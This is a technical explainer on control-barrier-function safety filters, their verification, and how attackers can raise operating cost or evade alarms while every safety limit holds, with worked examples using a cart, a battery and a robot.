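Suppose a cart's position $x$ must not exceed 10, and each command moves it by $u$, so $x^+ = x + u$. Take $h = 10 - x$, the distance left. For a system that moves in steps, the barrier condition becomes

$$h(x^+) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x)$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, each step may cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance. At $x = 9$ the remaining distance is 1, so the filter allows $u$ up to 0.2. If the nominal controller outputs 1, the filter sends 0.2 instead and the cart moves to 9.2. The next step can be at most 0.16, which takes the cart to 9.36. After ten steps it is at 9.89, and it never reaches 10.

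The filter leaves small commands unchanged when the cart has enough room, so a nominal controller that always commands 0.5 is not overridden until the cart passes 7.5. If someone pushes the cart to 10.5, where $h$ is −0.5, the filter requires $h$ to rise to at least −0.4, so the cart must move back by at least 0.1. All of this assumes that the filter reads the true position.

### Meeting the condition now and meeting it forever

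This cart can stop instantly at any time, because $u = 0$ always meets the condition. Suppose instead that the cart is too heavy to stop instantly, and the command changes its speed by at most 0.1 per step before the cart moves by its new speed. With the same $h$ and $\gamma$, the filter requires the new speed to be at most a fifth of the remaining distance.

If the cart is at position 0 with a speed of 1.4, braking fully right away would stop it at 9.1. Instead, the nominal controller commands an increase in speed to 1.5, which the filter allows because the cap at this distance is 2. Even with full braking from then on, the cart stops at 12, two units past the limit.

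The filter's problem stays feasible for two more steps. At 4.2, with more than half the distance left, full braking can only bring the speed down to 1.2, which is above the cap of 1.16, so no allowed command meets the condition any longer.

People often confuse the claim that some allowed command meets the condition at the present state with the claim that some allowed command will meet it at every state the filter can lead to. Only the latter claim gives a guarantee, and the theorem's second premise secures it. A log showing that the filter's problem was feasible throughout a thousand test runs is evidence only for the former.

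One repair is to lower $\gamma$ to 0.1. If the cart starts at rest and is never more than 10 units from the limit, its brakes can then always slow it as fast as the speed cap falls. But this makes the cart slower than it needs to be. At a distance of 10, the filter would cap the new speed at 1.0, although the cart could still stop in time from 1.3. The other repair is to choose a barrier function that includes the speed, such as the distance that would be left after full braking. In continuous time the barrier function has to include the speed, because a force doesn't change the velocity instantly, so $u$ doesn't appear in the condition for $10 - x$.

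Safety is harder to guarantee when a filter must enforce several constraints at once, because they can conflict even if each is easy to meet alone. For example, one barrier condition might require $u \le 0.2$ while another requires $u \ge 0.3$. Designers sometimes merge several barrier functions into one, but Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* that merging can shrink the safe set and does not in general guarantee a feasible problem.

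### Filters that keep a backup plan

Another way to get lasting feasibility is to act only when there is a complete escape plan. Like model predictive control, a *predictive safety filter* plans a sequence of commands and replans at every step. Each plan must also end in a *backup set*, a region where a simple known controller can keep the system safe forever. For the heavy cart, the backup set could be all positions up to 10 with the cart at rest. If the search for a new plan fails, the filter can safely follow the rest of the old one.

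Searching over whole sequences can be slow, and for complicated systems the solver may fail without warning. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, reduce the search to a single number, the time at which the vehicle switches from the nominal plan to a backup trajectory into the backup set. Their filter, gatekeeper, simulates a candidate trajectory and checks it against the constraints up to the moment it should reach the backup set. A candidate that passes becomes the *committed trajectory*. If no switching time works, the vehicle stays on the trajectory it committed to before.

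The candidate trajectory is safe until it reaches the backup set because the filter has checked it that far, and it is safe afterward because the backup controller keeps the vehicle inside the set. A check over a few seconds therefore guarantees safety for all time, provided that a valid committed trajectory exists at the start and the vehicle follows it as the model predicts.

In the cart example, gatekeeper would simulate "speed up once, then brake", which ends at 12, and reject it. "Brake now" ends at 9.1 and passes. The filter brakes one step before it is too late, unlike the position rule.

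Agrawal and Panagou also bound how much worse the result is than the best safe plan, measured by how far the vehicle departs from the nominal plan after the switch. They tested the method on simulated aircraft flying in formation around no-fly zones. It found near-optimal trajectories in about 1% of the time a standard optimiser needed. A poor backup controller would still make the filter overly cautious, because the filter cuts the nominal plan short whenever the backup controller's escape route is blocked, even if a better one exists.

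Some designers combine the two ideas and put a barrier condition on the backup trajectory. The trajectory must then stay safe at every instant, so the filter has infinitely many conditions, and a computer can check only finitely many. According to Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints*, engineers used such filters successfully while basic questions were still open, including the exact conditions for invariance and whether the resulting commands are continuous. The paper gives conditions under which Nagumo's theorem again reduces to barrier-type inequalities.

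### Computing the safe set by reachability

*Reachability* methods calculate the largest possible safe set directly. For each state they work out the smallest margin that the system would ever have if it did its best from there on:

$$V(x) = \sup_{\text{controllers}} \; \inf_{t \ge 0} \; h(x_t)$$

If $V$ is zero or positive, the state is safe. For the heavy cart at position 0, $V$ is 0.9 at a speed of 1.4 and −0.5 at 1.5. The calculation accounts for the limited brakes, so a filter that keeps $V$ from going negative does not fail the way the position rule did. Another version of the calculation assumes an opponent who picks the worst disturbance at every moment, which makes it well suited to defending against attackers.

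The usual method stores $V$ on a grid. With 100 grid points for each state variable, the cart needs 10,000 points, and a quadrotor with 12 variables would need $10^{24}$. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate such functions. This avoids the need for a grid, but the safety proof usually no longer holds. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) proves its safety theorems for an exactly computed function and then uses reinforcement learning to approximate it. The paper states that the guarantee does not extend to the learned version.

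### How verification is done

Verifying a barrier filter means proving that every state in the region has an allowed command that meets the condition. Checking one state is easy, but the region contains infinitely many.

If the equations are polynomials, the designer can look for a *sum-of-squares certificate*. Suppose $\dot x = -x$ and the state must stay between −1 and 1. With $h = 1 - x^2$ we get $\dot h = 2x^2$, and the barrier condition with $\alpha = 1$ becomes

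$$2x^2 + (1 - x^2) = x^2 + 1^2 \ge 0$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so writing a polynomial as one proves that it is nonnegative at every state. For larger problems, software searches for the squares by convex optimisation. Work cited in *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) applies convex methods of this sort to barrier functions under actuator limits. The matrix used in the search grows quickly with the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree 8, it has 15 rows with two variables and 1,820 with twelve. A failed search doesn't prove that the polynomial is negative somewhere, because some polynomials are never negative and still aren't sums of squares.

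Neural networks need other tools, called verifiers. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and returns *true*, *false* or *unknown*. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier *sound* if every property it declares true is true, and *complete* if it declares every true property true. Frequent *unknown* results from a sound verifier are inconvenient, but an unsound verifier is dangerous because it can declare a false property true.

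The sound method that needs the least computation is *bound propagation*, which uses the range of a network's inputs to calculate bounds on each layer's outputs in turn. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two neurons, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the bound on the sum is 2. The true maximum is 1, since the neurons are never both active. To prove that the sum stays below 1.5, a verifier can use *branch and bound*, splitting the input range at zero and finding a bound of 1 on each half. Other verifiers translate the network into logical or integer constraints and pass them to a general solver. Such methods are designed to be complete, but the problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the number of on-off patterns to consider doubles with every neuron.

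Proving that a network has some property doesn't prove that the machine it controls is safe. For example, a proof that a network always commands braking within five metres of a wall doesn't show that the car stops in time. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) makes this criticism of earlier work. Its method uses a verifier to bound what a network may command in each situation, then combines those bounds with a model of an aircraft's motion to give a guarantee about the probability of a collision. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) trains a controller network and a barrier network together, with a verifier in the training loop.

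Verifying the program that runs on the machine is harder still than verifying a mathematical description of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 checks of neural network code. CBMC gave the most correct answers. In its best configuration it got 375 checks right and 69 wrong, and reached no verdict on the rest. ESBMC made no mistakes in its best configuration, but it settled only 162 checks and mostly ran out of time or memory on the others. PeSCo made the worst kind of error for safety purposes, wrongly returning "true" between 10 and 27 times, depending on how it modelled the mathematics library.

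### Proofs in exact arithmetic, networks in floating point

Most proofs about networks treat the weights and activations as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In single precision, for example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0, because $2^{24} + 1$ is rounded to $2^{24}$. In double precision, or with the terms in a different order, the answer is 1.

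Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point error can invalidate a proof. They searched for inputs that refute a verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network. They also built networks that cause another type of verifier to return wrong results.

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the computer they run on. A sum like the one above can serve as a switch because it has one value in the verifier's arithmetic and another on the target machine, so a network can pass verification and still behave harmfully when deployed. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on such networks. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the proof is still about a different network from the one deployed. Interval methods can bound the deployed result if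 the order of operations that gives the extreme values is known, but hardware that adds numbers in parallel may change the order from run to run.

How much this matters depends on who chose the weights. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a certifier whose own calculations are exact and formally verified. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray's search found false certificates only for input changes of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and none at the sizes used in practice, between 0.141 and 0.3.

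In one experiment, an adversary edited a network's weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, these changes cancel almost perfectly. In single precision, the large numbers make rounding errors about a million times bigger. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false at the standard perturbation size. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

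Murray also presents a certifier that accounts for rounding. It rejected every certificate his counterexamples had refuted. He checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that applies it.

All of this work is on classifiers, so applying it to controllers is an inference. Ordinary rounding error seems a minor concern for a filter with any margin. Single-precision numbers near 10 are about a millionth apart, and a margin of a thousandth on the cart's position is about a thousand times larger. Rounding is a serious concern if the weights of a barrier network or state estimator came from an untrusted supplier, who can make the errors as large as the attack needs.

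### Margins for disturbances

The standard way to handle a bounded disturbance is to assume the worst and subtract it in the condition. Suppose each step of the simple cart also includes a push $w$ of at most 0.1 in either direction. The condition has to hold for the worst push:

$$10 - (x + u + 0.1) \ge 0.8\,(10 - x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \le 0.2\,(10 - x) - 0.1$$

At $x = 9$ the filter now allows only 0.1 instead of 0.2, and at 9.5 it allows no forward movement. Without a push, the cart stops half a unit short of the limit. This margin is the size of the push divided by $\gamma$, or 0.1/0.2. Raising $\gamma$ to 1 would reduce it to 0.1 but require much more abrupt braking. For a general system, the term to subtract is the largest amount by which the disturbance can lower $\dot h$.

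Suppose the designer leaves the subtraction out and someone pushes the cart forward by 0.1 at every step. The cart drifts past the limit and settles at 10.5, where the filter's backward command balances the push. The guarantee fails, but the violation is limited. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays in a set somewhat larger than the safe one, a property Lyu and colleagues call *input-to-state safety*. It requires no bound on the disturbance in advance, but a larger disturbance can cause a larger violation.

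The guarantee from So and colleagues assumes a limit on the total disturbance over the whole run instead of on its size at each moment. Their function gives the smallest total disturbance that could cause a failure while the system follows a fixed fallback policy. If that value is at least $D$ at the start, no total disturbance below $D$ can cause a failure. In one simulation, short, strong pushes exceeded the bounds assumed by ordinary reachability filters, and those filters let the system collide. The total disturbance stayed within $D$, and the new filter kept the system safe. The guarantee suits gusts and brief attacks better than sustained ones. If $D = 5$, an attacker who pushes by 0.1 per step reaches the limit in fifty steps, and the theorem no longer guarantees safety after that.

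### Margins for actuator error

An actuator can also do more or less than the filter commands because of wear, a weak battery or tampering. Lyu and colleagues multiply the command by a gain $\sigma$ and work out which values of $\sigma$ are safe. With a gain of 0.9, a command of 10 has the effect of 9. For the standard filter, the answer depends on which way the drift and the nominal command push at the edge of the safe set:

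| Drift at the edge | Nominal command at the edge | Gains the standard filter tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Outward | Either way | 1 and above |
| Inward | Outward | ½ to 1 |

If the drift pushes the system outward, the command has to hold it back, and a weaker actuator may fail to do so. If the drift pushes inward and the command pushes outward, a stronger actuator increases the outward push.

Lyu and colleagues show with examples that 1 is a hard boundary in both cases. In the first, the state must stay at or above zero and follows $\dot x = -11.1x - 1 + \sigma u$, with the command $u = 10.1x + 1$. At $x = 0$ the velocity is $\sigma - 1$, so any loss of gain, even 1%, takes the state below zero. Setting the velocity to zero shows that the state settles at about −0.009 with $\sigma = 0.99$ and at about −0.08 with half the gain. A small constraint margin would have prevented these violations.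 They warn that in other systems a large disturbance on top of the gain error can lead to a violation that keeps growing.

They also offer a stronger filter that tolerates any gain from ½ upwards, whatever the direction of the drift and the nominal command. They describe the drawback as extra control effort, but it looks more serious in their own example. The command becomes $30.3x + 3$, three times the original, and with the normal gain the state follows $\dot x = 19.2x + 2$. The system stays safe, but its state moves exponentially away from the limit, although the task was to bring it to zero.

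These results assume continuous control and actuators without limits, and the gain range of 1 and above depends heavily on both assumptions. The simple cart has no drift and moves in steps, and its filter allows it to cover up to a fifth of the remaining distance each step. If the motor moves the cart five times as far as commanded, the largest allowed step takes it exactly to the limit, and any higher gain makes it overshoot.

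### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the filter responds instantly, but Mestres and colleagues note that a solver may miss its deadline or make numerical errors, and that certifying one for every flight situation is difficult. They divide the states into regions, each with an explicit formula for the safe command, and call the solver only when the system enters a new region. The formulas require that the problem be feasible throughout and that the conditions active at any moment not duplicate one another.

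A proof cannot show that the designer specified the right limits. For example, a filter that keeps a robot's wrist out of a box does not stop a tool sticking out of the robot's hand from entering it.

The full list of assumptions is below, with examples that use the simple cart, $\gamma = 0.2$ and no reserved margin.

| Assumption | What has to be true | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The equations are right, and disturbances stay within the stated bound | A steady push of 0.1 per step takes the cart to 10.5 |
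| State | The filter works from the true state, or from an estimate with a known error bound | A gauge that reads 1 too low lets the cart creep up to 11 |
| Actuator | The plant receives the filter's command at the right strength, and the commands needed later are within its power | A motor with more than five times the expected gain overshoots the limit in one step |
| Timing | A fresh command arrives at every step | A frozen filter that repeats 0.2 from position 9 reaches the limit on the fifth step and passes it on the sixth |
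| Arithmetic | Rounding errors are smaller than the margin | A barrier network with tampered weights can rate an unsafe position as safe |
| Specification | Staying in the safe set really does prevent the harm | A load that sticks out by 1 hits a wall at 10 when the cart is at 9 |

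## Calculated damage: how much cost an attacker can add while every limit holds

Even if all of those assumptions hold and the filter has the true demand, an attacker who forges the forecast or has taken over the nominal controller can still influence which safe command the plant receives. Some safe commands cost much more than others.

### A bound from the safe commands

The following bound is an elementary calculation, not a published theorem. Let $U_s(x)$ be the set of commands that the filter passes in state $x$, and let $c(x,u)$ be the operating cost of command $u$ over the next step. The command that reaches the plant is in $U_s(x)$ whatever the attacker does, and so is the command that would have reached it without the attack. Their costs therefore differ by at most

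$$\Delta c \;\le\; \max_{u \in U_s(x)} c(x,u) \;-\; \min_{u \in U_s(x)} c(x,u)$$

An attacker can add at most the difference in cost between the highest-cost and lowest-cost safe commands. This bound holds regardless of the attacker's knowledge or perturbation budget, as long as the filter comes after the point of attack.

In the one-hour battery example, demand is 4 and charging by $u$ costs $(4-u)^2 + u^2$, which equals $8 + 2(u-2)^2$. Suppose the charger can deliver at most 2.5 units and the shortfall must not exceed 2.6. A filter given the true demand then passes any command from 1.4 to 2.5.

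| Forecast error | Nominal command | Command after the filter | Added cost, no filter | Added cost with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.72 |
| +1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The filter removes most of the damage from large errors but none from small ones. The safe command with the highest cost is 1.4, so the bound on added cost is 0.72, which an attacker reaches with an error of −1.2. The filter never intervenes in that attack, so an operator who counts interventions sees nothing unusual. If the filter used a forged forecast of 6 instead of the true demand, it would require at least 3.4 units of charging, and no allowed command would meet that requirement.

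The bound gets looser over a longer horizon. After the first step, the attacked and unattacked plants are in different states, so the bound for each later step has to use the largest and smallest cost anywhere in the safe set. Over $T$ steps, the added cost is at most $T$ times the difference between those two costs.

The 20 kWh battery with no demand must stay between 2 and 18 kWh and never charge or discharge faster than 5 kW. The highest-cost safe hour takes it from 13 to 18 kWh and costs $8^2 + 5^2 = 89$. The lowest-cost hour costs 0, so the bound for ten hours is 890. No attacker can reach that bound, because the battery can't go from 13 to 18 kWh every hour. The highest-cost ten-hour plan within the limits charges the battery to 15 kWh, then to 18, and leaves it there, which costs 635, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

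Even the exact figure of 635 is large, because the limits are meant to protect the battery and still allow a lot of waste. Since the cost is quadratic, doubling both the allowed distance from half-full and the allowed power would quadruple the highest possible cost in one hour, from 89 to 356. For an attacker with a small budget, the eigenvector calculation will often give a smaller figure than the calculation from the safe set, though it leaves out any cost that the filter adds.

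### Searching for the most expensive safe plan

Finding the 635 meant comparing whole plans instead of single hours. *Antagonistic control* (Lipp and Boyd, 2016) treats this search as a general problem. It keeps the dynamics and limits of an ordinary control problem but maximises the operating cost instead of minimising it. If a filter enforces only those limits, an attacker who controls the nominal commands can send the resulting plan through unchanged. A barrier filter also restricts how fast the system can approach a limit, so it may alter the plan and reduce the damage.

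Maximising a convex cost is much harder than minimising one, and Lipp and Boyd note that even simple versions of the problem are NP-hard. They therefore compute upper and lower bounds on the maximum.

The lower bound comes from the *convex–concave procedure*, which replaces the cost with its tangent at the current plan, finds the safe plan that maximises the tangent, and repeats. A convex cost never lies below its tangent, so each new plan costs at least as much as the last. The result depends on where the search starts. In the one-hour battery, a search from 2.1 stops at 2.5, with an added cost of 0.5. A search from 1.9 reaches 1.4, where the added cost is at its true maximum of 0.72. A search from exactly 2 stalls on the same flat spot as the gradient attack on the forecast.

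The upper bound comes from the *S-procedure*, which looks for a proof that no safe plan can cost more than a certain amount. For the battery, the proof is one line:

$$2(u-2)^2 = 0.72 + \tfrac{24}{11}(u-1.4)(u-2.5) - \tfrac{2}{11}(u-1.4)^2$$

The middle term is zero or negative for every safe command, and the last term is never positive, so the added cost can't exceed 0.72. In larger problems, software searches for the multipliers, and the bound it finds may be higher than the true maximum.

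Lipp and Boyd's main example is an *ambush*. The attacker controls both inputs of a randomly generated system with four states and tries to make a quadratic cost as large as possible at step 26, while keeping it below 0.1 for the first 20 steps to avoid detection. The attacker uses those 20 steps to move the system to a state from which the cost can rise quickly. With the starting state included, the upper bound showed that the plan they had found was the most damaging one possible.

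### Antagonistic Control: large damage behind a quiet output

Anand and Teixeira (2026), in *Antagonistic Control*, study a related problem with no fixed end time. An attacker drives a linear system, which starts at rest, with an input $u$. The output $y_p$ measures the damage, and the output $y_m$ has to stay small, for example because an alarm monitors it. In its simplest form, with the notation changed, the problem is

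$$\max_u \int_0^\infty \|y_p(t)\|^2\,dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int_0^\infty \|y_m(t)\|^2\,dt \le b$$

These integrals are called the *energy* of the outputs. The full version averages the damage over several outputs and allows several constraints.

A bound on energy is different from a limit that must hold at every moment. An output of 10 for a hundredth of a second has an energy of 1, and so does an output of 0.1 for a hundred seconds, but only the first would break a safety limit of 5. The energy bound is therefore a better model of an alarm that adds up deviations than of a safety filter.

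With one constraint, Anand and Teixeira compute the answer exactly with a *semidefinite program*, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. The system is $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, with $y_p = C_p x + D_p u$ and $y_m = C_m x + D_m u$. The program minimises $\mu b$ over a number $\mu \ge 0$ and a positive semidefinite matrix $P$, subject to

$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P + PA & PB \\ B^\top P & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} C_p^\top \\ D_p^\top \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} C_p & D_p \end{bmatrix} - \mu \begin{bmatrix} C_m^\top \\ D_m^\top \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} C_m & D_m \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0$$

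This condition has a simple meaning. Let $V = x^\top P x$ be a kind of stored energy. The matrix inequality states that, for every state and input,

$$\dot V + \|y_p\|^2 \le \mu \|y_m\|^2$$

Because $V$ starts at zero and can't become negative, integrating over time shows that the total damage is at most $\mu$ times the energy of $y_m$. That energy is at most $b$, so the damage is at most $\mu b$. The harder part of the theorem is proving that the smallest such $\mu b$ equals the worst damage.

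With several constraints, each gets its own multiplier, and the program minimises the sum of $\mu_j b_j$. In general this gives only an upper bound. One of Anand and Teixeira's examples is simple enough to check by hand. It amounts to a cart whose position and speed each have an energy of at most 1, and the damage is the energy of position plus five times speed. Expanding the square gives

$$1 + 25 + 10\int \text{position} \times \text{speed}\;dt$$

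The remaining integral is half the square of the final position. If the cart has to return to its starting point, the integral is zero and the damage is at most 26. If the count stops while the cart is still moving away, the integral can approach 1 and the damage can approach 36. Anand and Teixeira report exactly these two values, for attacks that must and need not return the system to rest. (They describe the system as asymptotically stable, which is a slip, since a cart left at a new position stays there.)

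The same distinction matters far more for their model of four connected water tanks, the kind of rig on which Teixeira and colleagues ran attacks in 2012. The attacker controls the pumps, and the alarm monitors the levels of the two lower tanks. The damage is at most 19.69 if the attack must eventually stop and let the tanks settle, and unlimited otherwise. The reason seems to be that hidden deviations show up in the lower tanks as the system settles, and the finite figure is calculated with the alarm limit applied to that late signal too. An alarm at that stage would be little use to the operator because the damage would already have happened.

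### Why the damage can be unlimited

Two kinds of *zero* in the system could allow unlimited damage. A zero is a rate of growth or oscillation at which a suitable input has no effect on a given output. If the zero is unstable, that input grows exponentially without affecting the output. Anand and Teixeira prove that the damage is unbounded if $y_m$ has an unstable zero that $y_p$ does not share. For attacks that return the system to rest, their upper bound on the damage is infinite under a corresponding condition on zeros on the imaginary axis, where the hidden input oscillates without growing.

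The other source is *relative degree*, roughly the number of integrations between the input and an output. For a system with a single input, the damage is unbounded if some part of $y_p$ has a lower relative degree than every part of $y_m$. Suppose a machine's speed follows $\dot x = -x + u$, and the alarm monitors a slow gauge, $\dot z = -z + x$. If the attacker makes the speed oscillate at frequency $\omega$, the gauge shows only $1/\sqrt{1+\omega^2}$ of the oscillation's amplitude. The speed signal then has 101 times the energy of the gauge signal at $\omega = 10$, and about 10,000 times at $\omega = 100$.

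However, faster vibration needs a larger command, and these theorems put no limit on the command. Capping the command amplitude at 1 limits the vibration at $\omega = 10$ to an amplitude of 0.1. "Unbounded" here means that the alarm doesn't limit the damage, although the motors may well limit it.

Anand and Teixeira propose integrating the damage output until its relative degree matches that of $y_m$. In practice they use leaky integrators, which gradually discount old values. In one example this reduces the calculated damage from infinity to 28.2. But integrating alters the damage measure and leaves the alarm and the plant's physical response as they were, so the attacker can still cause the same rapid vibration. The 28.2 figure also depends heavily on the leak rates, which they drew at random between 0.1 and 0.3. With one leaky integrator on each output, the calculated damage ranges from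 about 8 at a leak rate of 0.3 to about 69 at 0.1. A faster gauge or a limit on the command would do more to protect the machine.

They use sums of squares to extend the method to polynomial systems, and report an upper bound of 0.2507 for a two-state system. This bound appears to have the two outputs swapped. In the system as printed, a small steady input moves the damage output five times as far as the monitored one, so the true energy ratio is at least about 25.

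### When the filter's corrections add cost

Even without an attack, a barrier filter can add operating cost because it slows a system down near a limit, including on its way to a safe destination. For example, the cart from the previous section was still short of 9.9 after ten steps, although its actuator could have moved it there in one. An attacker who can choose destinations can add delay by picking ones close to the limit.

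The filter can also replace a command with one that has a higher operating cost, because the nearest safe command does not always have the lowest cost. Suppose a machine has two actuators, an operating cost of $u_1^2 + 20u_2^2$, and the safety condition $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$. An attack makes the nominal controller output $(2, 0)$, which has a cost of 4. The nearest safe command is $(1.5, -0.5)$, which has a cost of 7.25. If the filter measured distance with the same weights as the operating cost, it would send about $(1.05, -0.05)$, at a cost of about 1.1. Matching the weights takes little effort, but it helps only with the cost of the current step.

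*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a bound on how much task performance a filter can take away over time. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of the nominal policy, with each later step discounted by a factor $\beta$, and $J(\tilde\pi)$ that of the filtered policy. Then, with the notation changed,

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge J(\pi) - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\beta\,\epsilon}{(1-\beta)^2}\sqrt{D}$$

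Here $\epsilon$ is the most that a single command can gain or lose compared with the nominal policy's average, and $D$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their probabilities differ.

This bound is too loose for many uses. With $\beta = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $D = 0.01$, it allows a loss of about 1,400, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward cannot exceed 100. The bound also requires $D$ to be finite, which rules out an ordinary filter behind a deterministic policy, since the divergence is infinite as soon as the filter changes a command. The loss is measured relative to the nominal policy as it stands, so it excludes any waste an attacker has already added to that policy.

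### Resting points on the edge of the safe set

A barrier filter can also stop a system permanently away from its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* shows that when the nominal controller alone would bring the system to its goal from any state, these unwanted resting points all lie on the edge of the safe set, where the filter's correction exactly cancels the nominal motion. Their positions don't depend on which barrier function describes the set or on how fast the filter lets that function's value fall, so a designer can't remove them by adjusting $\alpha$.

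A small example shows how a controller can get stuck. A robot should drive to the origin, and its controller sets its velocity directly to $(-x_1, -kx_2)$, where $k$ determines how strongly it corrects sideways errors. A round post of radius 1 stands at $(2, 0)$, between the robot and the origin. When the robot reaches the post at $(3, 0)$, the nominal velocity is $(-3, 0)$, straight into the post. The filter cancels all of it, so the robot stops.

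If something nudges the robot around the post by a small angle $\theta$, its nominal velocity along the edge, measured away from the resting point, is about $(3-k)\theta$. The robot therefore slides around the post and reaches the goal when $k = 2$, but slides back and stays at $(3, 0)$ when $k = 4$. If the operating cost is the squared distance from the goal, the stuck robot adds 9 per unit of time for as long as the controller runs, without breaking any limit.

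This can happen without obstacles. In one of the paper's examples, a robot inside a disc stops for good at $(3, 3)$ because its nominal controller swings outward before turning towards the goal. The paper also shows that, apart from borderline cases, a single bounded obstacle in a plane creates an odd number of unwanted resting points, with one more unstable point than stable ones. One obstacle shape produces a stable resting point for every linear nominal controller that would otherwise reach the goal, though a nonlinear controller might avoid it. In three dimensions, the filtered system can also circle an obstacle forever.

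Neither this paper nor its 2026 successor, described below, includes an attacker, so what follows is an inference. A false command or a push that lasts a few seconds could move a system into the region from which it drifts to a stable resting point, where it would stay after the attack ended. In the battery example, by contrast, no new harm occurs once the forecast is correct again. An attacker who can choose goals may not need to falsify anything, because with $k = 4$ and a post directly in the way along the $x_1$ direction, the trap exists whenever the goal is less than three radii from the post's centre. An unstable resting point is less useful to an attacker, who would have to keep correcting the robot's position to hold it there.

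In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) try to remove the stable resting points by tuning the nominal controller and the filter together. They simulate many trajectories and adjust the controller's gains, the weights that the filter uses to measure distance, and $\alpha$. The training objective penalises distance from the goal along each trajectory and at its end. The method keeps the nominal controller stable throughout training.

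In the test with five elliptical obstacles in a box, the original design had three stable resting points and one unstable one. After training, only unstable ones remained, and every sampled trajectory reached the goal. With a single obstacle, one unstable point remains whatever linear controller the designer chooses. The tests used a simple simulated robot in a plane, and sampled trajectories can miss a small region that leads to a stable point, where the robot would be trapped. An attacker who can change the gains after training could bring the stable points back.

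### Limiting the cost, shrinking the safe set or watching the meter

The most direct remedy is to have the filter enforce a cost limit as a constraint. In the one-hour battery, a limit of 8.5 narrows the safe commands to between 1.5 and 2.5 and reduces the worst added cost from 0.72 to 0.5. But if demand rises to 5, even the best command has a cost of 12.5, so no command meets the limit. The limit therefore has to change with the true demand. To set it, the filter has to compute the best command itself, which leaves little for the nominal controller to do.

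A cost budget for a longer period can replace the hourly limit. The filter subtracts each hour's cost from the budget and reserves enough to return the system to its lowest-cost state. With no demand, returning the 20 kWh battery to half-full costs at least about 0.62 times the square of its distance from half-full. A budget of 100 would cap ten hours of damage at 100 instead of 635. However, the attacker can use up nearly all of it in two hours, and the filter must then return the battery to half-full and keep it there, which turns the cost attack into a denial of service. With real demand, the budget must also cover the highest-cost day without an attack, which leaves the attacker plenty to waste on a low-cost day.

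The usual penalty for exceeding a limit would keep such a problem feasible but weaken the guarantee. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that uses a learned estimate of the cost of its future interventions. The filter's performance bound includes a tolerance and the total amount by which the filter relaxed its condition, and both may grow with the horizon, according to the paper. Intervention cost is also a different quantity from operating cost, and it would be zero in the battery attack with an error of −1.2.

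A tighter safe set leaves the attacker fewer high-cost states. If the 20 kWh battery had to stay between 6 and 14 kWh, holding it at the upper limit would cost 16 an hour instead of 64. The attacker could do more damage by switching between 9 and 14 kWh at full power, for an average of 33.5 an hour. Halving the power limit as well would bring the worst case down to 16, but the operator would lose half the usable storage and half the power even when no one attacks.

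The shape of the safe set also matters. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* proves that unwanted resting points disappear if the safe set contains exactly the states where a *Lyapunov function* is below some value. Such a function always falls as the nominal controller brings the system to its goal, so an uncompromised controller never triggers the filter. For the robot and the post, the simplest such set is a disc around the goal that stops short of the post, so the robot could no longer work on the far side of the post.

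Monitoring restricts the system least. Lipp and Boyd suggest running their calculation continuously from the current state. In their example, one monitor estimates how high an attacker could push the cost within five steps, and another estimates how few steps the attacker would need to push it to a failure level. An operator can compare that time with the time needed to respond. The convex–concave search may miss the worst attack, and the S-procedure may raise false alarms. If the system's dynamics don't change, the operator can compute the S-procedure bounds in advance and look them up.

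A simpler monitor tracks operating cost, but it is slow to detect an attack that adds only a little each hour. Suppose normal hourly cost varies independently from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 2, and the alarm goes off when the average is three standard errors above normal. An attack that adds 0.5 an hour takes about 144 hours to detect and does 72 units of damage in that time. An attack that adds 0.25 an hour takes about 576 hours and does 144 units. The operator can remove much of the normal variation by subtracting what the best plan would have cost for the actual demand, but this requires demand readings that the attacker can't forge.

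## Proofs that allow for false measurements and hijacked actuators

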